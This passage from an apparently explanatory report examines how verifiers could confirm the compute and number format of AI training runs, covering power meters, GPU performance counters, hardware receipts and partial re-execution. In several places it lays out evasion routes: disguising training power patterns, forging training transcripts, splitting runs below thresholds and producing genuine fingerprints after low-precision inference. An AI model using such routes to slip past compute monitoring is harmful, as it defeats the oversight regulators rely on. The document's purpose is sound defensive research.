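A ratio of 4 is too pessimistic for actual training. NVIDIA measured a speedup of 1.59 for NVFP4 training. Using that value for γ and keeping the A100's other figures gives a β of about 1.0. That is well above 0.66, and a verifier still couldn't exclude a hidden run as large as the chip's whole BF16 capacity.

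### What further checks would achieve

Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier also knows | Worst-case β | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The declared format | 1.16 | the verifier has confirmed that the work ran in that format |
| The clock speed and data location | no figure | no method is ready for use |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution | 0.34 | the verifier's hardware closely matches the operator's |
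| The kind of undeclared work | 0.071 | it costs at least as much as two measured examples |
| The overhead of a chip in use | 0.059 | the chip was warm and had data loaded throughout |

Re-execution means running part of the declared work again on hardware the verifier trusts. The verifier can then measure the energy per operation instead of allowing for any value between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. Some error remains because no two chips match perfectly, and Kimpson and colleagues assume it is 0.05 pJ per operation. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2% or 3%, and a difference of that size would put β between 0.29 and 0.32. An error of 0.2 pJ, which they use for hardware from different vendors, would raise β to about 0.54.

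These re-execution figures depend on knowing the clock speed. If the operator's chip ran at a different speed and voltage from the verifier's, the energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, β stays at about 1, so re-execution adds almost nothing once the format is confirmed.

The study lists three possible sources for the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the operator can't forge, the data centre could fix the clock speed by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None is deployable today, and the first two would lose some of the independence that makes a power meter attractive.

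The biggest improvement after that, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the undeclared work produces something useful, which multiplying zeros does not. To measure something closer to real use, the researchers ran an INT8 version of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, on real text in two configurations. The one that used less energy took at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros.

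Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that that figure is a weak basis for a general limit. It comes from running an already trained layer and is higher than the energy used by a plain FP16 multiplication, so better software could probably do the same work with less energy. If useful INT8 work used 1 pJ per operation, their formula would give 0.18 instead of 0.071.

The last step narrows the range from 41.2 watts to 31.3 by excluding the overhead of a cold, unused chip. Uncertainty about overhead still accounts for about 70% of the β of 0.059. If a trusted instrument at the site measured the overhead directly, β would fall to about 0.030.

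### From one chip to a data centre

The study's energy readings came from the A100's own counter, but a verifier would want to avoid relying on the operator's chips. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so the researchers used a 5% margin from NVIDIA's documentation for much older chips.

A meter on a server's power cable would also pick up energy that the GPU's counter leaves out, which adds to the uncertain overhead. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), which measured a server with two Blackwell GPUs, lists the sources of this extra energy use as the processor, memory, fans, storage, and losses in voltage conversion and the power supply. The verifier depends more on knowing the overhead when its other checks are better. If the overhead range per chip doubled to 82 watts, the formula's first figure would rise only from 1.16 to 1.28, but the figure with re-execution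 would rise from 0.34 to 0.59.

Nobody has extended β to a whole data centre, where the operator chooses how to divide the declared work among chips and formats, and each chip has its own limits on energy and time. A data centre with 10,000 A100s running for 90 days would have a capacity of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in FP16. If the same β applied to the whole data centre, the undeclared work that a meter couldn't exclude would be 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations at a β of 1.16, which is more than the EU's training threshold, and 1.4 × 10²⁴ at 0.059. With 100,000 chips, even the lowest β would leave room for an undeclared run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which also exceeds the threshold.

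Energy totals are more useful for ruling out large runs at small sites. At the H800's measured efficiency on random numbers, 10²⁵ operations would take at least 1.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in FP16 or 0.8 GWh in FP8, not counting the rest of the server. A site of H800s that used less than 0.8 GWh almost certainly didn't train a model above the EU threshold. But a 10-megawatt data centre uses that much in under four days, so this test can rule out such a run only at small sites or over short periods.

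The cut-off also has to fall as chips improve. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 1,287 megawatt-hours for roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. At the H800's FP8 efficiency, the same energy would be enough for 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Part of that fifty-fold difference arises because the H800 figure comes from a benchmark, which uses less energy per operation than a real training run.

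The verifier also has to decide where to measure power. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring power from outside a data centre needs the electricity company's cooperation, misses power generated off the grid and can't distinguish a small data centre from other customers.

### Recognising training from its power pattern

Other recent research has been more successful at identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe on a GPU's power cables that took 10 million readings per second. From these readings, they distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

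Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by a single H200 during permitted work, then flagged any current that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing prohibited training, including training he had disguised. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

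The result depends on a clean, complete recording of the permitted work. If training contaminates that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. Kimpson also used only one small model, with 168 million parameters, and didn't test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. The method uses only the pattern of the current, not its overall size, so it provides no energy total from which to estimate operations.

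A meter for a whole data centre can't take readings nearly as fast, but it may not need to, because power rises and falls only about once a second during large training runs, as thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. With at least two readings per second, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective disguise tested, it still detected 87% of runs within a day. In a small experiment, training with that disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss.

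These results come from simulated power data. The researchers simulated inference with their own model, which they haven't checked against measurements. The meter detects a regular rhythm in power draw, which some inference and non-AI work can also produce.

The rhythm of a site's power draw is a poor guide to the number format. Switching from BF16 to FP8 would shorten each cycle, but so would processing less text per step. The rhythm also doesn't show how much computation ran. If an agreement banned all training at a site, detecting the rhythm could be enough to justify an inspection. Under a threshold such as the EU's, training is legal and the verifier needs to know how much computation it used. Kimpson and colleagues note that estimating this would require the energy total, which limits the amount of computation only weakly if the operator is trying to hide it.

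## Can the chip itself count operations by format?

Today's chips can only partly count operations by format. NVIDIA's GPUs record how long their Tensor Cores are busy, and the newer ones can separate 16-bit work from INT8. It is less clear whether they can distinguish FP8, and NVIDIA lists no FP4 counter alongside the others. The counters' readings also pass through software that the declarer usually controls, unlike those of an external power meter. Researchers have designed more trustworthy ways of counting, but these would take years to build, and the most detailed design doesn't record the number format.

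### What existing counters record

A performance counter is a small circuit that counts how often a certain event happens on a chip. Data-centre staff read NVIDIA's counters through its monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager, mainly to find underused chips. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a page of the software's manual, the software takes readings once a second by default and at most ten times a second. Each reading is an average over the interval and doesn't show which program or instruction caused the activity.

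| Reading | What it records |
|---|---|
| Tensor activity | share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores were active, in any format |
| HMMA activity | the same, for 16-bit multiplications only |
| IMMA activity | the same, for INT8 multiplications only |
| FP16, FP32 and FP64 activity | share of cycles in which the chip's ordinary arithmetic units were active |

The names in the last row are easy to misread. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, a list of all the readings, notes that FP16 activity excludes HMMA, the 16-bit operations run on the Tensor Cores. A chip training a model in FP16 could therefore show FP16 activity close to zero.

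A newer edition of NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* adds running totals of active cycles for all Tensor Core work and separately for HMMA, IMMA and two other instruction types. None is specific to FP8 or FP4. But the *DCGM Metrics Reference* from Harvard's Kempner Institute, an AI research institute, lists an FP8 reading called QMMA. It also describes the HMMA reading as available from the H100's generation onward, so the A100 may offer only the combined figure.

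| Chip | 16-bit and INT8 separately? | FP8 separately? | FP4 separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | perhaps not | has no FP8 mode | has no FP4 mode |
| H100 | yes | sources conflict | has no FP4 mode |
| B200 and B300 | yes | sources conflict | no counter listed with the others |

Anyone with an H100 could find out which readings include FP8 work by running a long series of FP8 multiplications and watching which ones rise. If only the combined total rises, a verifier could subtract the 16-bit and INT8 cycles from it and treat the rest as mostly FP8. On a B200, the rest could be FP8 or FP4, so the possible operation counts would still differ by a factor of two.

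Where separate counters exist, they have an advantage over a developer's description of a run because they record the arithmetic the chip did. They would record the simulated FP4 experiments on A800 chips as work in a wider format, and they would not record DeepSeek-V4's post-training as 4-bit arithmetic.

### From a reading to a number of operations

A counter of this kind measures time, so a verifier has to convert the reading:

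operations = active share × clock cycles × operations per cycle

In an example from NVIDIA's manual, an A100 does FP16 multiplications with its Tensor Cores active 93% of the time. Multiplying 93% by the datasheet's peak of 312 trillion operations per second gives 290 trillion, but the test program measured about 253 trillion. The estimate is 15% too high, probably because the datasheet assumes a clock speed of 1.41 GHz and the chip was running more slowly. A speed of 1.23 GHz would explain the whole gap. Using the actual number of cycles instead of an assumed clock speed removes this error.

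The number of operations a chip does per cycle depends on the format. An A100's Tensor Cores together do 221,184 operations per cycle in 16-bit formats and twice as many in INT8. An hour at the activity level in NVIDIA's example comes to 9.1 × 10¹⁷ operations if the work was 16-bit and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ if it was INT8. On a B200, the same reading would mean twice as many operations if the chip used FP8 instead of BF16, and four times as many if it used FP4.

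With counters, the verifier therefore no longer has to assume a utilisation when making a hardware-based estimate, but still needs to know the format. For example, suppose a B200 trains at 1,850 trillion operations per second, with 80% of the operations in FP4 and 20% in BF16. Each format then keeps the Tensor Cores busy for about 16.4% of the time, and the combined reading is 32.9%.

| What the verifier uses | Estimate (trillion operations per second) |
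|---|---|
| Combined reading, assuming BF16 | 740 |
| Combined reading, assuming FP4 | 2,960 |
| Separate readings for BF16 and FP4 | 1,850 |

Bit-weighted compute is much easier to get from the combined reading, because an active cycle on the A100, H100 or B200 does about the same amount of bit-weighted compute in every main Tensor Core format. In the B200 example, 32.9% of 36,000 trillion is about 11,800 trillion bit-weighted operations per second, which matches the total for the true mix. This method assumes that full activity corresponds to the peak rate in each format, and it fails on the B300, whose FP4 and INT8 rates are unusual.

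The counters on most of these chips therefore already work for a measure that no training threshold uses. The EU counts operations equally, which requires separate readings for each format.

A perfect count of executed operations can still differ from the legal total, because it includes recomputation, which the European Commission lets providers leave out, and any other work the chip did in the same period. NVIDIA's software can help with shared chips if the operator has split the GPU into partitions (up to seven), because it can report readings for each one.

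### Finding the training hours

A verifier checking a training threshold also has to know which of the counted operations were for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's routine readings are enough to identify training. They recorded nine signals once a second: power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory were, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server.

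The dataset contains 445,310 sets of readings from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 400.

The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training a model in 98.2% of cases. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work, and it was almost as accurate with five seconds of data as with thirty. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the classifier was trained on one data-centre GPU and tested on another, which is encouraging for use on future chips. Accuracy was lower on training disguised as other work.

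None of the nine signals gives the number format or a count of operations. One of them, GPU utilisation, measures only the share of time in which some program was running on the chip, so it can be high while the Tensor Cores do very little. The classifier would therefore have to be used with Tensor Core counters. Suppose a site's counters add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, of which 0.8 × 10²⁵ were undisguised training. If the classifier's errors fell evenly across the work, it would attribute about 0.83 × 10²⁵ to training, which is 3% too much and a far smaller error than a mistake about the format would cause.

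More detailed measurements are possible but slow. Rahman and Tajdari cite another method that reads 24 counters through NVIDIA's tool for debugging individual programs. It adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A month of training would take more than a year, so this method suits short spot checks. According to NVIDIA's manual, the debugging tool can also conflict with the routine monitoring. Staff have to pause the monitoring first, which leaves gaps in the record that a verifier would need explained.

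### Receipts that travel with the data

Large training runs use thousands of chips, and adding up their separate counts doesn't show which operations went into which model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a verifiable "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording the computation behind it. Training starts from random weights, which take almost no computation to make, so the receipt for the finished weights would cover the whole run.

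Their design adds a guarantee processor to each AI chip, a small and openly documented processor that checks how the chip is used. A tamper-proof enclosure protects both. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how the counting would work when all data entering or leaving the chip has to pass through the guarantee processor:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to erase any stored data.
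2. The guarantee processor creates a new session ID for the chip and sets its count to zero.
3. The count rises as the chip works.
4. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every chip that could have contributed and the count for each.
5. The receiving guarantee processor adds any chips that are new to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps whichever count is higher.
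6. When a result leaves the cluster, it carries a signed certificate containing the log. Adding up the entries gives the total.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

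The log is small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the ID, 12 bytes for the count and one bit to show whether the source is a chip or outside data. A log of a million sources takes up about 30 megabytes, compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. Recording every instruction would be far harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce 10 kilobytes of such records per second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second.

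Data from outside the cluster could contain the results of earlier computation. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that the log include a hash of such data, a short code that identifies it exactly, so that an auditor can later confirm where the data came from. Alternatively, the system could accept outside data only after a delay. If each run had to stop at 10²⁶ operations and the delay was three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would take more than two years.

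The total in a receipt is closer to an upper limit than to a legal count, because it includes everything a contributing chip has done since its session began, including work unrelated to the model. If a developer distils a large model into a smaller one on the same cluster, the smaller model's receipt would also include the larger model's training, which the Commission's guidelines exclude. But Petrie and Aarne note that the log may also miss work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic text, which the guidelines can require providers to count.

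### Adding the format to a receipt

The proposed log entry holds one integer per chip and has no field for the number format. A verifier could use it to count every operation equally but couldn't calculate a bit-weighted total from it.

A simple fix would be for each entry to hold five counts instead of one, for 32-bit formats (including TF32), 16-bit formats, FP8, INT8 and FP4. The rule of keeping the higher number would work for each count separately, since no count ever falls. An entry would grow to about 76 bytes, and the log for a million sources to about 76 megabytes. A receipt for 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in FP8 and 0.1 × 10²⁵ in BF16 would then total 1.3 × 10²⁵ if all operations count equally, or 0.7 × 10²⁵ in 16-bit equivalents. The designers would also need a rule for multiplications whose inputs are in different formats, such as 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. US export controls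 use the wider of the two.

Getting the counts is harder. Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor has an up-to-date count for its own chip and list several ways to obtain one. They also suggest that developers could declare each operation as the chip performs it.

| Source of the chip's count | Would it show the format? |
|---|---|
| Performance counters | only for formats with their own counter |
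| The program code sent to the chip | yes, if the chip runs that code faithfully |
| Power draw | no |
| The developer's declaration of each operation | yes, if the guarantee processor checks it |

This choice also affects equal counting, even though that requires only one number in the log. A guarantee processor that relied on the combined Tensor Core reading would have to know the format to convert active cycles into operations. If it assumed BF16 during an FP4 run, the operation count on every receipt would be too low by a factor of four, but the signatures would still be valid.

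Inspecting the numbers in a chip's memory wouldn't reliably reveal the format of its operations either, because the chip can store weights in one format and multiply them in another.

### Who controls the count

A reading is only as trustworthy as the hardware and software it passes through. Reading NVIDIA's counters requires administrator rights on the server. The cloud provider can hold those rights and take the readings when a developer rents ordinary cloud servers, but a developer that owns its data centre holds them itself. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the operator can't switch off, alter or fake the readings.

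The H100 already has some of the protection needed. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) explains that the chip has secret keys built in at the factory and checks that its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, carries a valid signature. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report that another processor can verify. This report can show that the chip is running genuine firmware, but it isn't a signed count of operations. Kimpson and colleagues write that the attested monitoring firmware needed for such a count doesn't yet exist.

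Attestation also has to cover a whole cluster to be useful for a large training run. Ansari describes it as limited to one GPU at a time, citing the 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues. But they also reported that NVIDIA had suggested it would add multi-GPU support in its next generation, so the limit may no longer apply to the newest chips.

Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to use and puts on-chip metering in the second-lowest category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He compares three designs:

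| Design | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the existing counters | changes to current firmware | the counters were built for debugging, not to resist tampering |
| Add a guarantee processor in an enclosure | new hardware beside the chip | one point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
| Spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip | a new chip design | each block is physically exposed |

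The first design would be the quickest, but it needs the manufacturer's cooperation because secure boot rejects firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Petrie and Aarne note that each NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors, one of which has access to everything on the chip. In principle, NVIDIA could program that processor to sign the counter readings. A rival government would then have to trust proprietary firmware from an American company, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne prefer a separate processor with a public design.

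The security blocks would take up little space. Ansari cites a proposal for 10,000 of them with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, or at most half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks would track a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes, so to distinguish formats they would need the same extra detail as the receipts.

Replacing the existing stock of chips would take longer than designing the circuits. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years in total for hardware built into the chip. If manufacturers started in late 2026, the new chips would become widespread between 2030 and 2034 by these estimates. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card, which handles traffic between servers, could be ready sooner because other companies could make it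 and fit it to existing machines. But the card would still rely on the chip's own counters or program code to determine the number of operations.

Ansari considers adapted counters good enough in the near term for domestic regulation with cooperative cloud providers, and he reserves the enclosed processors for international agreements. The most useful addition domestically would be separate, clearly documented counts of active cycles in FP8 and FP4. If the chips already keep these counts internally, NVIDIA could make them available through software. Otherwise, adding them would require a new generation of chips.

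## Can re-running part of the work confirm the declared format?

A verifier who repeats part of a training run in the declared format can check whether the result matches the weights the developer saved. Rounding to 4 bits changes numbers far more than rounding to 16, so a run in a narrower format than declared should fail this check. There is good evidence that re-running can detect a narrower format in inference, where a few hundred tokens of output can be enough to reveal 4-bit weights. For training, researchers have shown that two honest parties can get identical results on small models, but they haven't shown that a re-run can catch a wrongly declared format in a large one.

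### What the developer has to save

The basic design comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings and random seed, the training data in the order the model saw it, and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The check then works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the settings and the ordered data by recording a hash of them.
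2. After training, it gives the verifier hashes of the full transcript, including the checkpoints.
3. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and repeats the training steps that followed it.
5. The verifier accepts the segment if the new weights are close enough to the later checkpoint.

Committing early makes it harder to invent a false history, because the developer doesn't yet know what weights the training will produce. For a low-precision run, the committed settings would have to include the format of every layer and the step at which any format changed.

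A developer could train on 31.1 trillion tokens in NVFP4 but declare 19.6 trillion in BF16. Billing records and formulas would not reveal this internally consistent lie, but re-running part of the training could. Between two genuine checkpoints, the model would have processed 59% more text than the transcript lists, so re-running the listed steps would produce different weights even if the format made no difference. For a threshold that counts every operation equally, checking the number of tokens matters more than checking the format.

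### Why honest results differ

Two honest runs of the same segment can still produce different weights, because the result of adding floating-point numbers depends on the order in which they are added. Just above 256, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds it down to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first, the total is 258. Likewise, in the E4M3 kind of FP8, 16 + 1 + 1 can come to either 16 or 18.

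Chips usually keep running totals in a wider format, which makes these differences much smaller. Rounding the total to a narrow format can enlarge them again. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example that adds 10.02, 13.162813 and 0.2 in FP32 in two different orders. The totals differ only in their last digits, but they are so close to the midpoint between two FP16 numbers that one rounds to 23.375 and the other to 23.391.

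The order of addition varies because each type of GPU divides a large multiplication among its circuits differently, and because delays in fetching data change which part finishes first. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a training run exactly on one type of GPU, but the same run on another type produced a different model. When a chip runs a finished model, the order can also depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

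### How the tolerance limits detection

The verifier therefore has to accept some difference between the two sets of weights, and any change of format with a smaller effect than this tolerance will pass. Rounding to the nearest value changes a typical number by at most about 0.4% in BF16, 6% in the FP8 format E4M3 and 20% in FP4, so when the declared format is BF16, a hidden FP4 run should be easier to detect than a hidden FP8 run.

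Checking a run that the developer openly declares as FP4 is harder. A tiny difference between two chips' results can make a value round to the next FP4 number, which may be 50% larger. The tolerance has to allow for these jumps, so it will also let through more kinds of false declaration.

Differences also build up from step to step, so short segments allow a tighter tolerance. But short segments require more checkpoints. Each checkpoint must include the weights and the optimiser's state (the running averages that training uses to set the size of each step). At 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a 550-billion-parameter model takes up 6.6 terabytes, and a thousand take up 6.6 petabytes.

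Stochastic rounding adds differences unrelated to the hardware. If a gradient has a one-in-five chance of rounding up, two honest runs with independent random draws would disagree on it 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The transcript therefore has to record the random seeds, including the seed for the random sign flips in NVIDIA's Hadamard transform.

A seed alone may not be enough to reproduce the random numbers used in a run. Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard PyTorch function produced different random numbers for long inputs even with the same seed, so they wrote their own version of the step that used it. A verifier re-running part of an NVFP4 run would need the developer's random-number code, and would have to apply the random numbers to the same values in the same order.

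### Getting an exact match in training

If honest runs matched exactly, the verifier wouldn't need a tolerance and could detect almost any change of format. Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact matches for two small models. In their scheme, an auditor repeats the whole run and compares hashes of its checkpoints with the trainer's. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the two runs differ.

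The trainer calculates in a wider format than the finished model needs and rounds each layer's result to the target format. This usually removes the small differences between chips, but not when two chips' results fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two target-format values. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a result is so close to a midpoint that another chip might round it the other way. The auditor uses this log to round the same way.

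In the experiments, the chips calculated in FP64 and rounded to FP32. The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. For every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types, the trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights. Without the log, their weights diverged. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per training step.

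The method takes a lot of time and storage for large runs. Keeping the log made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. At that rate, even a model this small would produce about 780 petabytes of logs over 20 trillion tokens, the length of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining. A developer whose own cluster gave repeatable results could perhaps recreate the log only for the segments the verifier picks.

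Calculating in a wider format also seems to defeat the purpose of low-precision training. But a developer might be able to multiply in FP8 and log how it rounds the chip's wider running totals. Rounding to a narrower format may also require fewer corrections, since the auditor needed none when the researchers rounded to 27 bits instead of 32. They didn't test FP8 or FP4, however, and left training across many chips to future work.

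### Checking the format of inference

Checking inference takes fewer resources than checking training because the verifier can process a whole answer in one pass, while the provider has to generate it token by token. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens, compressed into 258 bytes. The verifier recalculates these values and compares their exponents and mantissas with the saved ones.

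Honest runs with different GPUs and attention software disagreed on at most 28 of the 128 exponents, while using the wrong model produced at least 125 mismatches. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 mismatches. They report 100% accuracy at detecting changes of model, prompt or precision, but they chose the limits after studying the errors in these same experiments.

The result for precision also covers only FP32 and BF16. BF16 work always failed an FP32 check, by a wide margin, but FP32 work passed a BF16 check. Detecting BF16 work declared as FP32 is more useful for checking training compute, because a developer hiding operations would declare a wider format than it used. For FP8 and BF16, Ong and colleagues report only preliminary experiments. They could tell the two formats apart, but by such a small margin that the check might be reliable only if both sides use the same hardware setup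 and attention software.

Karvonen and colleagues got better results by comparing many tokens instead of applying one fixed limit. They developed two methods:

- Token-DiFR needs only the text and the random seed the provider used to choose each token. With the same seed, the verifier should choose the same token over 98% of the time, and the method measures how far off the provider's choice was in the remaining cases.
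- Activation-DiFR compares short fingerprints of the model's activations, which the provider has to save while it generates the text.

The tests of both methods used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and BF16 as the declared format. With false alarms allowed on 1% of honest batches, Token-DiFR could distinguish 4-bit weights from BF16 almost perfectly within 300 tokens at best, and within a few thousand for the largest model on mixed hardware. Activation-DiFR needed 2 to 4 tokens. To detect a subtler change, storing only the attention values in FP8, Token-DiFR needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and Activation-DiFR up to about 20.

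These tests also show that a looser tolerance makes low-precision computation harder to detect. To detect the FP8 attention values reliably in the 30-billion-parameter model, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes of fingerprint per token when both sides used H200s. When the provider used A100s and the verifier H200s, it needed 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much. One legitimate software package differed from the reference by about as much as the FP8 change did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs. A verifier who had to accept that package would have trouble detecting the FP8 change.

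Even the strong 4-bit result is about how the provider stored the weights, not how the chip multiplied them. For the largest model, the researchers used a file labelled "w4a16", meaning 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Chips normally run such a model in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Method | Work checked | Largest model tested | Evidence on number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | training | none (a proposed design) | none |
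| Srivastava and colleagues | training | 117 million parameters | exact match at FP32, but no test with a false format |
| Ong and colleagues | inference | 70 billion parameters | FP32 and BF16 separated in one direction, small margin for FP8 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | inference | 30 billion parameters | 4-bit weights detected within 300 to a few thousand tokens, or 2 to 4 with fingerprints |

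In reinforcement learning, inference checks can cover the stage in which the model generates its answers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run in which untrusted computers generated the answers and other computers checked them with TOPLOC. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and checking only a random sample could save more time. This would suit post-training like DeepSeek-V4's, where the answers and the weight updates used different formats, but the updates would still need a separate re-run. Shavit notes that the developer can't commit to reinforcement learning data in advance, because the model hasn't generated it yet.

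### Trusted hardware, protected data and cost

A developer is unlikely to hand over its weights and training data, and a verifier can't rely on a re-run on the developer's own machines. Shavit proposes a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the real transcript there, the cluster checks it against the hashes, and the verifier learns only whether the checks succeeded.

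Baker and colleagues use the same arrangement in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One layer combines re-running with sensors such as power meters. Physically secured chips would check that the declared work is reproducible, and the sensors would help check that it accounts for all the computing the data centre did. The design can work with existing AI chips, but someone would have to build the trusted clusters and sensors. It also needs better tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. Koopmanschap and Barten found that three of the eight treaty proposals they compared, including this one, use re-running.

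Neither Shavit nor Baker and colleagues report a measurement of how much compute re-running takes as a share of the original. Shavit expects the compute needed to grow in proportion to the developer's compute and says developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one. If the verifier repeats the work in the same format, the share of the original compute it uses equals the share of segments it picks.

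Suppose a transcript has 1,000 equal segments and the verifier re-runs 30 of them (3%) at random. If 10% of the segments are false and a re-run always exposes a false one, the verifier has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance is 26%. Re-running this few is reasonable because a developer has to falsify many segments to change its declared total by much. If the developer declared the wrong format for the whole run, re-running a single segment should be enough to expose it.

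Re-running 3% of a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 45,000 chip-hours on B200s at the NVFP4 speed NVIDIA measured, or 29 days on a trusted cluster of 64 B200s. The cluster would also have to divide each batch of data differently from a cluster of thousands of chips, which changes the order of the additions and may require a wider tolerance. A cluster of H100s would be even slower because it would have to simulate the 4-bit arithmetic in a wider format.

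In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the auditor repeats the entire run, so auditing takes more compute than the original run. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a trusted auditor, but they are even slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite one that takes 22 minutes per training step for a network of 10 million parameters, compared with 6 seconds for training and auditing with their own method.

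### What a match proves

A match within a tight tolerance is good evidence that the declared steps lead from one checkpoint to the next with the rounding of the declared format, but it doesn't show which circuits did the work. BF16 has enough digits to hold any NVFP4 number and its block's scaling factor exactly, so a chip could multiply the same 4-bit values in BF16 and get the same products. It is more worrying if a developer declares BF16 for work done in FP4, but that is harder to hide because rounding to FP4 discards digits that the BF16 re-run keeps.

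A developer might instead forge the transcript. Shavit's comparison of checkpoints comes from an earlier method called proof of learning, which other researchers have found ways to fool. He considers a secure version an unsolved problem because the developer knows the true history and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the original run. A simple forgery is to report a long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended, so that every part stays below the threshold. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed.

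Inference has a similar gap. A provider could generate an answer with a 4-bit model, then run the text once through the BF16 model to produce genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the extra pass cancels out the savings, but they also say that processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, so some of the savings might remain. This method is harder to use against Token-DiFR, which also checks the choice of tokens.

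Even a genuine transcript doesn't show what else the chips did. A developer could declare one run truthfully and train a second model on the same machines. To look for this, the verifier can time the re-run to measure speed in the declared format, calculate how many chip-hours the declared run should have taken, and compare that with the chip-hours billed. At 1,850 trillion operations per second per chip, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 1.5 million B200-hours. If the bills show 2 million, the extra half a million hours could have been used for another 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Part of the gap could also be time lost to communication and failures, which is greater on large clusters than on a small trusted one. Re-running also supports power measurements, for which Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran.

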